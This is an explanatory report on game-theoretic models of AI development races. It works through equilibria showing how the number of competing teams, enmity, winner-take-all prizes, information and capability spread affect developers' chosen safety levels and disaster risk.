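# How Competition Lowers Safety in Models of AI Races: The Number of Teams, Enmity and Winner-Take-All Prizes

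## What these race models ask and the terms they use

An AI race model is a short mathematical description of several developers who compete to build a powerful AI system first and who each decide how much care to take. Researchers have built such models since 2013 to examine the worry that developers who would all prefer a careful race end up in a careless one because none of them wants to lose. The models belong to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide.

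The situation is much the same in all of these models. Several teams, which may be companies or states, work toward the same goal, and reaching it first is worth more than reaching it later. Taking precautions slows a team down. If the winner's system goes badly wrong, it harms everyone, including the teams that lost.

Modellers give different reasons why safety holds back capability. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points to computing power, because chips that run safety research cannot run capability research at the same time. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two rival states and assume that safety reduces capability, since checks and staged deployment slow a project down. A race model has to include some such trade-off, because no team would gain anything by dropping precautions that took no time or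 resources.

Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that no disaster follows if that team wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.9 therefore causes a disaster one time in ten. A team's capability is how fast it could develop AI if it took no precautions. Enmity is how bad a rival's safe victory is for a team, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Disaster risk is the probability that the winner's AI causes the shared disaster.

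Because the teams share any disaster, a team that speeds up endangers its rivals as well as itself. A self-interested team ignores the danger to its rivals. Gan calls this the hazard externality. In his model with three equal labs, each lab takes into account only a third of the hazard its own speed adds.

### A race between two teams

In an example with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short, two equally capable teams, A and B, choose their safety levels at the same time. If the levels are equal, each team has a 50% chance of winning. Each 0.01 by which A's safety level is below B's adds one percentage point to A's chance, up to 100%. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. Enmity is therefore 1, because a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

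This is already a game in the technical sense: it has players, choices, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the chance that its victory is safe:

$$U_A = s_A\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + s_B - s_A\right)$$

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. Setting the slope of A's payoff to zero gives $s_A = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}s_B$. If B takes every precaution ($s_B = 1$), A does best at 0.75. A then wins three times in four, and three in four of its wins are safe, so its payoff is about 0.56, compared with 0.50 if it matched B's full safety. The same formula applies to B, so B will not stay at 1 once A is at 0.75.

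| Rival's safety level | Best response | Payoff to the team that responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.39 |
| 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The slide stops at 0.5, where each team's choice is a best response to the other's. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. It is symmetric because both teams choose the same level.

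When both teams have cut safety to 0.5, each expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would get if both kept full safety, because a disaster follows the race half the time. Neither can get out of this situation alone, since a team that returned to full safety while its rival stayed at 0.5 would never win. Each cut gave a team an advantage that its rival's next cut removed, so the teams end with the same even odds of winning they started with, but now with a risk of disaster.

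*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the report that began this literature, suggests that teams could reach the equilibrium without solving equations, by trimming their safety a little at a time in response to one another. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a crowded enough market keep racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at or above human level across a wide range of tasks) even when AGI's expected value to them is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

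A game can also have several equilibria. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but above all want to sit together. Meeting at either shop is stable. In some games, a team can prefer that everyone pause and still gain by not pausing when the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Someone in the two-team race above could sincerely say the same, because both teams prefer mutual full safety to where they end up. But if one team kept to full safety, the other would still gain by cutting its own safety to 0.75. In a game like the coffee shop example, a team would not gain by cutting safety while its rival kept to full safety.

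### Why safety is a level and not a yes or no

Some models offer only two choices. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a participant is either SAFE, paying a cost and developing at normal speed, or UNSAFE, skipping the cost and developing faster. Roussel and colleagues let each state either pause, with a safety level of 1, or race, with a safety level of 0.85. They argue that a two-way choice is closer to how governments decide.

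In a model with only two safety levels, the size of the danger is an assumption. If the two teams above may choose only 1 or 0.85, both choose 0.85, and disaster risk is 15 percent because the modeller wrote 0.85 into the rules. If enmity then falls from 1 to 0.8, both teams still choose 0.85, so the change appears to have no effect. When the teams can choose any level, the same change raises equilibrium safety from 0.5 to 0.625 and cuts disaster risk from 50 to 37.5 percent. Most claims about AI races concern how much safety falls, and a continuous safety level lets a modeller work that out.

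The choices a model gives teams can even change what kind of game it is. Suppose teams can choose only full safety or a safety level of 0.4. A team that cuts to 0.4 against a fully safe rival is sure to win, but its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Full safety on both sides is then an equilibrium, and so is 0.4 on both sides. If teams can also choose the levels in between, full safety on both sides is no longer an equilibrium, because a team gains from a small cut. A result that a mutual pause is stable may therefore depend on whether teams can cheat a little. A choice between two levels may fairly describe a complete halt to training that others can observe, but it can hardly describe how much testing to do before a release.

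### The claims to be tested

Four claims about competition and safety come out of this literature, the first two and the last of them directly from the 2013 report.

1. More teams lower safety. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has less to lose from making its own victory unsafe. Armstrong and colleagues hold that fewer teams are safer "in most situations", which already concedes exceptions.
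2. More enmity lowers safety. The worse it is to see a rival succeed, the more danger a team will accept to prevent it.
3. Winner-take-all prizes lower safety. If second place pays nothing, the gap between winning and losing is as wide as the prize. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, trace a race to the bottom to first-mover advantages that lead firms to deploy too early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a much stronger claim: with a strictly winner-take-all payoff, players race however large the catastrophe would be.
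4. More information lowers safety. Armstrong and colleagues found disaster risk lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. They call this surprising, and it does run against the usual view that openness between rivals calms them.

The third claim needs care because authors use "winner-take-all" to mean different things. Roussel and colleagues use it for the top of a scale of how much the winner gains over the loser. That scale includes hostility, so it is close to enmity. Gan uses the term for a race in which the first lab to arrive is almost certain to win. This describes decisiveness, or how surely a small advantage in speed wins the race, which is separate from how the prize is divided. For example, a race that the fastest runner always wins can still have a large second prize, and a lottery can give the whole prize to one ticket drawn by chance.

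Safety can also fall without raising the risk of disaster much. In the 2013 model, only the winner's safety level affects that risk, so a lot of carelessness does little harm if the teams that cut corners mostly lose. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any lab, so carelessness by losing teams adds to the risk too.

### Where the models come from

AI race models descend from economic models of patent races from around 1980, in which firms spend on research and the first to succeed takes the patent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, sort these patent models into two groups. The early ones, by Loury, by Lee and Wilde, and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz, tied the number and size of firms to the speed of research through a single investment decision. Later ones let firms watch each other's progress and react, so a firm that was behind could leapfrog the leader or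 become discouraged. Research in the patent models could be wasteful or too fast. The AI models add the possibility that it ruins all the competitors at once.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their race model in October 2013 as an eight-page technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The model gives each team a capability, lets teams trade safety for speed, and solves for the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. The journal *AI and Society* printed a version, *Racing to the precipice*, in 2016. Its abstract says that if the results "persist in more realistic models and analysis", they point to ways of making AI development safer. Other papers have since adapted the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), for instance, restated it for firms and described the result as a race to the bottom on safety.

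The more realistic models came mostly in 2026, when a number of economists took up the subject. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Choi and colleagues study when firms deploy. The two papers by Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that a team decides once and for all. In *Racing to Ruin*, from July, two firms advance until they choose to stop for good, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September, they can slow down, pause and resume at any time. Gan's paper followed in November.

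*Cooperating against Catastrophe* tries to determine when profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. It opens with the public debate over that question in 2026. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, described each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that by mid-September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow.

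### What a model of this kind can settle

A stylised model helps identify which assumptions a conclusion depends on. In the two-team race, suppose that each hundredth of safety given up raises a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point instead of a whole one. Equilibrium safety then rises from 0.5 to its maximum, and disaster risk falls from 50 percent to zero, even though the teams are as hostile as before and the prize is the same. The claim that rivalry between enemies makes AI unsafe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much a team gains by reducing safety.

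These models cannot tell us the real probability of disaster. In the baseline of Gan's paper, the most heavily numerical of the group, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule for all labs would lengthen that stretch to 69 months. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the sensitivity of the contest so that racing labs choose the research effort he has assumed for them. He presents the figures as a scenario, not as estimates of catastrophe risk, so quoting the 75 percent as a finding of the model would mistake an assumption for a result. The 15 percent in the model of Roussel and colleagues is also an assumption. They chose it, in light of expert surveys, as the risk that comes with racing, and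 they use the model only to work out when states would accept that risk.

Roussel and colleagues point out that equilibrium analysis identifies which combinations of choices are stable given the players' incentives, but does not predict what the players will do. Real teams may misjudge the danger, care about more than winning, or never settle at an equilibrium.

In a 2013 footnote, Armstrong and colleagues listed several simplifications in their model (teams know capabilities exactly or not at all, every team is equally hostile to every other, and nothing unfolds over time) but judged it good enough to give useful insights. In 2016 they added the condition that the insights should still hold when the model's assumptions change, which is a better standard. Nobody knows the exact rules under which companies or states compete, so a claim is much more likely to apply to them if it holds across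 changes in how teams win, what they know and when they may reconsider than if it holds under only one set of rules.

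## Setting up the game and solving it

The two-team example assumed that each hundredth of safety a team gave up added one percentage point to its chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues derive that rate from differences in ability between the teams. A small cut in safety often changes who wins if the teams are bound to be nearly equal in ability, but rarely does if they may turn out very unequal.

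The rules of the 2013 model fit in a paragraph. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ and is independent of the other teams' numbers. All teams choose their safety levels *s* at the same time. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. With a probability equal to the winner's safety level the AI is safe, in which case the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. Team *i*'s expected payoff is therefore

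$$u_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if team } i \text{ has the highest score,} \\ (1-e)\,s_{\text{win}} & \text{if another team has it,} \end{cases}$$

where $s_{\text{win}}$ is the safety level of the team that wins.

### What each rule commits a modeller to

Each team's capability is drawn at random from the same range, so no team is the favourite before the draw. The draws are independent, so a team that learns it is strong learns nothing about its rivals. This independence is doubtful for AI developers. They hire from the same pool of researchers and buy the same chips, so a strong team has some reason to expect strong rivals.

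Capability is also fixed, so a team cannot invest to raise it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuild the model for two states that compete for a dangerous military technology. They justify fixing capability by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to increase its military budget by much. This argument is weaker for AI companies. Gan, for example, assumes that their computing power doubles every six months.

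Because the model subtracts safety from capability (*c* − *s*), any team that goes from no precautions to full safety gives up exactly one unit of capability. The last hundredth of safety takes away no more capability than the first, though most engineers would expect it to take away the most. The subtraction also rules out precautions that improve a team's performance. Miles Brundage questions this assumption in *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He suggests that safety and capability may support each other if customers reward careful companies, or if useful systems need long practice working with people. To the extent that they do, teams are not in the kind of race the model describes.

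The team with the highest score is certain to win, so luck plays no part once the scores are set, and a lead of one thousandth is worth as much as a lead of one half. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption because it implies that states understand the research process perfectly. Like Roussel and colleagues, they instead use a smooth curve that gives the team that is behind some chance of winning.

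The values 1 and 0 in the payoffs only set a scale. The important assumption is that a disaster is equally bad for everyone and wipes out the whole value of winning. A disaster could do this without killing anyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives the example of a disaster that leads to a complete ban on the technology, which would leave every firm with nothing. Keeping *e* at or below 1 excludes teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. These payoffs are not specific to AI, as readers of the 2013 report remarked in an online discussion, *AI arms race*. One of them applied the payoffs to bioengineering, where the winner becomes healthy and wealthy, the others get part of the benefit, and a failure releases a plague on everyone.

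Even a completely selfish team has a reason to take precautions, because a disaster would leave the winner with nothing. *Superintelligence 28* makes this point in response to a loose reading of Bostrom's book that treats precautions only as a penalty on performance. If they were only a penalty, no team would take any, even without rivals. In the 2013 model, a team that cuts its safety to zero wins a prize worth nothing, so the equilibrium usually lies between no safety and full safety.

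In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues defend the rule that only the winner's safety matters by arguing that if a careless team gets to a disastrous AI before the others, it has won the race. The rule fits a danger that comes with the finished system, but not one that comes with every large experiment along the way.

Finally, each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level only once. A commenter in *AI arms race* objects that a lab's leaders might raise safety sharply if they came to believe their current work was dangerous. The model doesn't let them do so later, unlike the continuous-time game of Fudenberg and Koh.

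The model has a different solution for each of three assumptions about what a team knows when it makes its choice. I illustrate all three with two teams, maximal enmity and a capability range of one unit (*n* = 2, *e* = 1, μ = 1). In this example, the draw gives one team a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.5.

### No team knows any capability

In the first scenario, a team does not know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this is close to the real situation in AI research, where organisations know what money and talent they have but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on what states know, since a state would probably have some understanding of how to build a new technology.

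With no information, all teams are in the same position, so we look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level *s*. Each of the *n* teams then wins with probability 1/*n*. Whether *s* is an equilibrium depends on whether one team would gain by cutting its safety by a small amount ε.

The cut changes the winner only if the team would otherwise have finished behind its best rival by less than ε. The team's capability is equally likely to take any value in a range of length μ, so the probability of this is ε/μ, whatever the best rival's capability. The team's chance of winning therefore rises by ε/μ, however many rivals there are.

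Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*. The expected gain from the cut is thus ε·*es*/μ. The cost arises in the races that the team would have won anyway, which are a fraction 1/*n* of the total. In those races its victory is now less safe by ε, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. No team wants to make a small change when gain and cost are equal:

$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

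with a maximum of 1, which the teams reach when μ is at least *en*. Every team has the same safety level, so it makes no difference to the danger which of them wins. Disaster risk is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{en} \ \text{ if } \mu < en, \qquad 0 \ \text{ if } \mu \ge en.$$

In the worked case, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the teams score 0.3 and 0, and the stronger team wins. The result matches the earlier two-team example because μ = 1 gives the same trade-off between safety and the odds of winning.

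Armstrong and colleagues check only small changes in safety, so the reader has to check larger ones. Their argument shows that a team's payoff is flat at *s* = μ/(*en*), but a payoff can be flat at a local peak, or even at a minimum, while a large change in safety would give a much higher payoff. In the worked case, a team that cuts its safety by *d* from 0.5 while its rival stays at 0.5 wins with probability ½ + *d* − *d*²/2. A team that instead raises its safety by *r* wins with probability (1 − *r*)²/2. In both cases, the team's payoff is its probability of winning times its own safety level.

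| Safety level, with the rival at 0.5 | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 71.9% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 28.1% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.125 |

A team that takes no safety precautions wins seven races in eight but gains nothing from winning, while a team that takes every precaution wins only one race in eight.

The same holds for any number of teams and any enmity above zero. A cut of *d* raises the chance of winning by at most *d*/μ and lowers the advantage of winning over losing from *es*, which equals μ/*n* at the equilibrium, to μ/*n* − *d*. The product of chance and advantage is then at most

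$$\left(\frac1n+\frac d\mu\right)\left(\frac\mu n-d\right)=\mu\left(\frac{1}{n^2}-\frac{d^2}{\mu^2}\right),$$

which is below its starting value of μ/*n*² for every *d* above zero. A rise of *r* multiplies the starting value by (1 − *r*/μ)ⁿ(1 + *nr*/μ), and that factor is below 1 as well. The solution is therefore a true equilibrium.

This scenario also shows most clearly how much the results depend on the rule that only the winner's safety level counts. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace that rule with a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. If the two count equally, a winning team gets only half the benefit of its own precautions, so it has less reason to take them. In the worked case, with the highest score still winning for certain, their formula gives a safety level of 0.25, which raises the disaster risk from 50 to 75 percent.

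### Each team knows only its own capability

States and companies usually have some idea of their own strength and try to hide it from others. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Soviet biological weapons programme, which worked in closed cities that most maps left out. In this second scenario a team can adjust its safety to its own capability *x*, so it chooses a rule, *s*(*x*), that assigns a safety level to every capability it might have. An equilibrium is now a rule that is best for a team at every *x* when its rivals follow the same rule and it knows only how likely each of their possible capabilities is. Game theorists call this a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

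Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team ends up with a higher score, because if extra capability lowered a team's chance of winning, the team would do better to destroy some of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their version. When higher capability means a higher score, the most capable team always wins. A team with capability *x* therefore wins if all *n* − 1 rivals have less, which happens with probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

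Now let a team cut its safety by ε. It overtakes rivals who are slightly more capable than it is, but how far up the range does the cut take it? Stronger teams convert part of their advantage into safety, so when capability rises by one unit the score rises by only 1 − *s*′(*x*), where *s*′ is the slope of the safety rule. An extra ε of score therefore overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *s*′) higher. Multiplying that distance by the probability density of the best rival's capability gives the increase in the chance of winning:

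$$\frac{(n-1)\,x^{n-2}}{\mu^{n-1}}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-s'(x)}.$$

As before, each race that changes hands is worth *es*, and the cost is ε times the probability that the team would have won anyway, ε(*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting gain equal to cost and cancelling common factors leaves

$$e(n-1)\,s(x)=x\,\bigl(1-s'(x)\bigr).$$

A rule that is proportional to capability, *s* = *ax*, solves this if *e*(*n* − 1)*a* = 1 − *a*. Hence

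$$s(x)=\frac{x}{en-e+1},$$

again with a maximum of 1. The equation has other solutions, but they go to infinity as *x* approaches zero, and a safety level cannot do that.

A weak team chooses a low level of safety under this rule. It wins only when its rivals are even weaker, so it has less to lose by making a victory unsafe than a strong team does, which expects to win.

Disaster risk is now an average, because the winner's safety depends on the winner's capability. The largest of *n* capabilities has the density *nx*ⁿ⁻¹/μⁿ, and averaging 1 − *s*(*x*) with those weights gives

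$$1-\frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en-e+1)} \ \text{ if } \mu<en-e+1, \qquad \frac{(en-e+1)^n}{(n+1)\,\mu^n} \ \text{ if } \mu\ge en-e+1.$$

In the worked case, the rule is *s*(*x*) = *x*/2. The teams with capabilities 0.8 and 0.5 choose safety levels of 0.4 and 0.25. The more capable team wins, and the risk of disaster in that race is 60 percent. Over all possible draws, the higher of the two capabilities averages two thirds, so the winner's safety averages one third and the overall risk of disaster is 66.7 percent.

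Larger changes do not raise a team's expected payoff in the worked case. The rival's score is half its capability, so a team that aims for a score of *k*, up to one half, wins with probability 2*k*. Its safety is then *x* − *k*, and its expected payoff is 2*k*(*x* − *k*). This is a parabola that peaks at *k* = *x*/2, the score the rule produces. A score above one half would lower safety further without raising the chance of winning, which is already 100 percent at one half.

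### Every team knows every capability

States sometimes reveal their capabilities on purpose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they tested hydrogen bombs in 1952 and 1953, and spies can also reveal them. Once capabilities are public, the race depends on the lead Δ, the gap in capability between the top two teams.

Suppose the leader keeps a safety level *S*. The second team starts Δ behind, so to overtake it must go below *S* − Δ. A victory at that level is worth at most *S* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*S*. Overtaking does not pay as long as

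$$S-\Delta\le(1-e)S, \quad\text{that is,}\quad S\le\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader keeps the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/*e*, or full safety if the lead Δ is at least *e*.

Armstrong and colleagues give the leader's safety level but not the second team's, which is needed to verify the equilibrium. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the second team keeps 1 − *e* times the leader's safety. When the leader is below full safety, this makes the two teams' scores equal, so the model also needs a rule that the more capable team wins a tie. With that rule, the leader would lose the race if it kept more safety, and would make its victory less valuable if it kept less. The second team could win only by cutting safety further, which would leave it with less than it gets from the leader's safe victory. Any third team starts further back and would have to cut even more.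 No team gains by changing its choice alone, so this is an equilibrium, though not necessarily the only one.

To find disaster risk, one averages 1 − *S* over all possible leads. The gap between the best two of *n* capabilities has the density *n*(μ − Δ)ⁿ⁻¹/μⁿ, and the result is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} \ \text{ if } \mu<e, \qquad 1-\frac{\mu^{n+1}-(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{(n+1)\,e\,\mu^n} \ \text{ if } \mu\ge e.$$

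In the worked case, the leader's safety level equals its lead. If the two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the second team's is zero, so the risk of disaster is 70 percent. The lead averages one third over all draws of capability, so the average risk of disaster is again 66.7 percent.

The last two scenarios give the same number because both formulas reduce to 1 − μ/(*n* + 1) when *e* = 1 and μ is at most 1. The race then has the structure of a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Capability corresponds to the item's value to a bidder, the score to the bid, and safety to the winner's profit. In an auction with independent and evenly distributed valuations, the winner's average profit is the same whether or not the bidders know one another's valuations. With lower enmity or a wider range of capabilities, the risks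 in the two scenarios differ.

### What μ does

The top of the capability range, μ, is the least intuitive quantity in the model and probably the most important. Full safety always sets a team back by one unit of capability, so μ measures how large the differences between teams can be compared with that setback. At μ = 1 the setback equals the whole distance between the weakest and strongest possible teams, and at μ = 10 it is a tenth of that distance.

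*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* interprets μ as the average difficulty of developing AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. That is a little misleading, because only differences in score decide the winner. If every team's capability rose by the same amount, no team would have a reason to change its safety level. Safety in this model depends on the possibility that the teams differ widely in capability.

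The formulas give the following disaster risks for two teams with enmity 1.

| μ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

Near μ = 0, the teams are practically identical, and none of them takes any safety precautions. If they all chose the same positive level of safety, one team could lower its level slightly and go from an equal chance of winning to near-certain victory, with almost no added risk. The same would be true at every lower level until safety reached zero.

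Full safety can also be an equilibrium, even between teams for whom a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. It then needs no enforcement, because neither team gains by cutting its safety. Suppose μ = 2 and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. If both keep full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 54.9 percent of the time, but its expected payoff falls to 0.49. If it cuts its safety to 0.5, it wins 71.9 percent of the time, but its expected payoff falls to 0.36.

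In the other two scenarios, the risk shrinks as μ grows but never reaches zero, because both teams may be weak, or they may be close in capability.

Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about μ, which they see as mostly a property of the technology. They suggest only steering research toward approaches in which taking risks gains a team little. This suggestion follows from the model, but the model provides no way to measure μ, and the table shows that the risk of disaster depends heavily on it. Two people who agree about how many teams there are, how hostile the teams are and what the teams know can still disagree about whether disaster is nearly certain or impossible, because one assumes μ = 0.1 and the other μ = 2.

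### Mistakes to avoid in reading the model

A safety level *s* of 0.5 is a probability, not half of a team's budget. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest the budget reading when they describe their states as dividing a research budget between capabilities and safety, but nothing in the model requires *s* to add up to a fixed total with anything else. A team with a capability of 0.2 can choose full safety and end with a score of −0.8.

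In Gan's model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to customers, capability research and safety research. The baseline safety share is 5 percent. When he imposes a safety share of 25 percent on every lab, the probability of catastrophe in a race falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a safety level of 0.25 means a 75 percent chance of disaster by definition. To apply that model to a company's actual spending, one would first need to know how much a given amount of spending lowers the chance of disaster. Gan has to assume such a relation, with diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share makes a lab learn about safety only 1.5 times as fast.

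The equations of the 2013 model contain no time and no sequence of safety cuts. The "race to the bottom", in which teams trim safety step by step, is a story about how they might reach the equilibrium, and it depends on where they start. In the worked case with no information, suppose two teams begin at full safety and each repeatedly chooses its best response to the other's last choice. Their safety falls from 1 to 0.82, 0.70 and 0.62, and on toward 0.5. If they begin with no safety, the same procedure raises it from 0 to 0.33, 0.44 and 0.48, toward the same 0.5. A lab that has been adding precautions over the years is therefore as consistent with this equilibrium as one that has been dropping them.

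A third misreading comes from the phrase "public information", which refers only to capabilities. Even in that scenario, the teams do not see one another's safety levels before choosing their own. In equilibrium, each team correctly predicts what the others will do. Because the teams choose simultaneously, Armstrong and colleagues' explanation that the second team has no interest in cutting its safety "to compete with the top team" does not describe a reaction to something that team has observed.

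The result could be very different if teams could observe each other's safety levels. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If both teams choose at the same time, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the second team chooses 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If the second team instead chooses first, and the leader can see that the choice is binding, the second team cannot win, because the leader would match any cut in safety. It therefore chooses 0.8, which lets the leader keep full safety and still finish first. The second team's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the leader's rises from 0.4 to 1, and the risk of disaster falls to zero, with capabilities and enmity unchanged.

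## Testing whether more competitors lower safety

In the 2013 model, when enmity is 1 and the capability range is one unit, teams that know nothing about capabilities each choose a safety level of 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.2 if there are five. The risk of disaster therefore rises from 50 to 80 percent.

Adding three teams to a two-team race lowers the expected harm to a team that cuts safety, but doesn't change the benefit. A small cut of ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ whether it has one rival or four. The cut hurts the team only in the races it would have won anyway, which are half of them with two teams and a fifth with five. Every team has this incentive, so whichever one wins will have cut safety for the same reason.

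Each additional team lowers safety by less than the one before. The third lowers the safety level by 0.17 and the fifth by 0.05. If capability matters a great deal, several teams can join without lowering safety. For example, with μ = 5 and enmity 1, up to five teams keep full safety, and a sixth raises the risk to 17 percent.

### Where an added team makes the race safer

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in their own model. When each team knows only its own capability and the capability range is wide, more teams can lower the risk. Their explanation is that only weak teams take risks in this scenario, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. The formula for that scenario gives these risks when enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5:

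| Teams | Disaster risk |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 1.25% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 7 | 2.6% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 20 | 55% |

The risk falls until there are four teams and then rises. Adding a team tends to make the winner more capable, because the best of five teams is usually stronger than the best of two. It also makes every team less careful at any given capability. With two teams, a team chooses full safety once its capability reaches 1.5. With five teams the threshold is 3, and with nine it is 5, the top of the range. The benefit of a more capable winner outweighs the loss of care only when there are few teams and enmity is moderate. At enmity 1, the risk rises from 5.3 percent with two teams to 5.4 percent with three and 16.7 percent with five.

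For a narrow capability range, Armstrong and colleagues write that adding teams "will certainly worsen the situation". Their formula does not bear this out. With enmity 0.05 and μ = 0.5, a third team lowers the risk from 68.3 to 65.9 percent. In general, when the range is narrow, one more team lowers the risk if

$$e<\frac{1}{n^2+n+1},$$

which means enmity below 1/7 for a third team and below 1/13 for a fourth. Teams that hardly mind losing barely react to a new rival, so the main effect of the rival is a more capable winner, who can afford more safety. Few people would describe competing AI companies as that friendly. At an enmity of 0.5, the value Armstrong and colleagues plotted for this comparison, their sentence is correct.

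### The shape of the capability distribution

In their 2013 model, Armstrong and colleagues assume that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. They give no reason for this assumption, and the effect of adding teams depends on it. The calculation below, which is original to this report, keeps the scenario in which no team knows any capability but allows capabilities to follow any distribution, with density *f*(*x*) and probability *F*(*x*) of falling below *x*.

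When all teams keep the same safety level, a cut of ε changes the winner if the team would otherwise finish less than ε behind its best rival. The probability of this is ε*D*, where

$$D=\int f(x)\,(n-1)F(x)^{n-2}f(x)\,dx.$$

As before, winning instead of losing is worth *es*, and the cost of the cut is ε/*n*. Setting the two equal gives *s* = 1/(*e·nD*). The second-best of *n* capabilities has the density *n*(*n* − 1)*F*ⁿ⁻²(1 − *F*)*f*, so *nD* is the average of *f*/(1 − *F*) at the second-best team. Therefore

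$$s=\frac{1}{e\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[h(X_{\text{second}})\right]},\qquad h(x)=\frac{f(x)}{1-F(x)},$$

with a maximum of 1. Statisticians call *h* the hazard rate of a distribution, though it has nothing to do with the hazard of a disaster. Among teams that get as far as capability *x*, it measures how densely they bunch just above it.

With evenly spread capabilities, the hazard rate grows without limit near the ceiling μ. Its average at the second-best team is *n*/μ, so the formula gives the familiar μ/(*en*). With exponential capabilities, each further unit is as hard to reach as the last, so the hazard rate is the same everywhere and the formula doesn't depend on the number of teams. The last column of the following table uses a distribution with a heavier tail, in which a team exceeds *x* with probability (1 + *x*/0.8)⁻². In every column, enmity is 1 and the distribution is scaled so that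 two teams choose a safety level of 0.5.

| Teams | Even spread up to 1 | Exponential, mean 0.5 | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Larger changes in safety do not pay in any of these cases either, so all the entries are equilibria.

If capabilities have an upper limit, added teams cluster near it, and close finishes stay as common as before. If capabilities are exponentially distributed, the chance that a small cut in safety changes the winner falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, as does the team's expected loss from the cut. If the distribution has a heavy tail, one of ten teams is likely to be far ahead of the other nine, so cutting safety rarely changes the winner.

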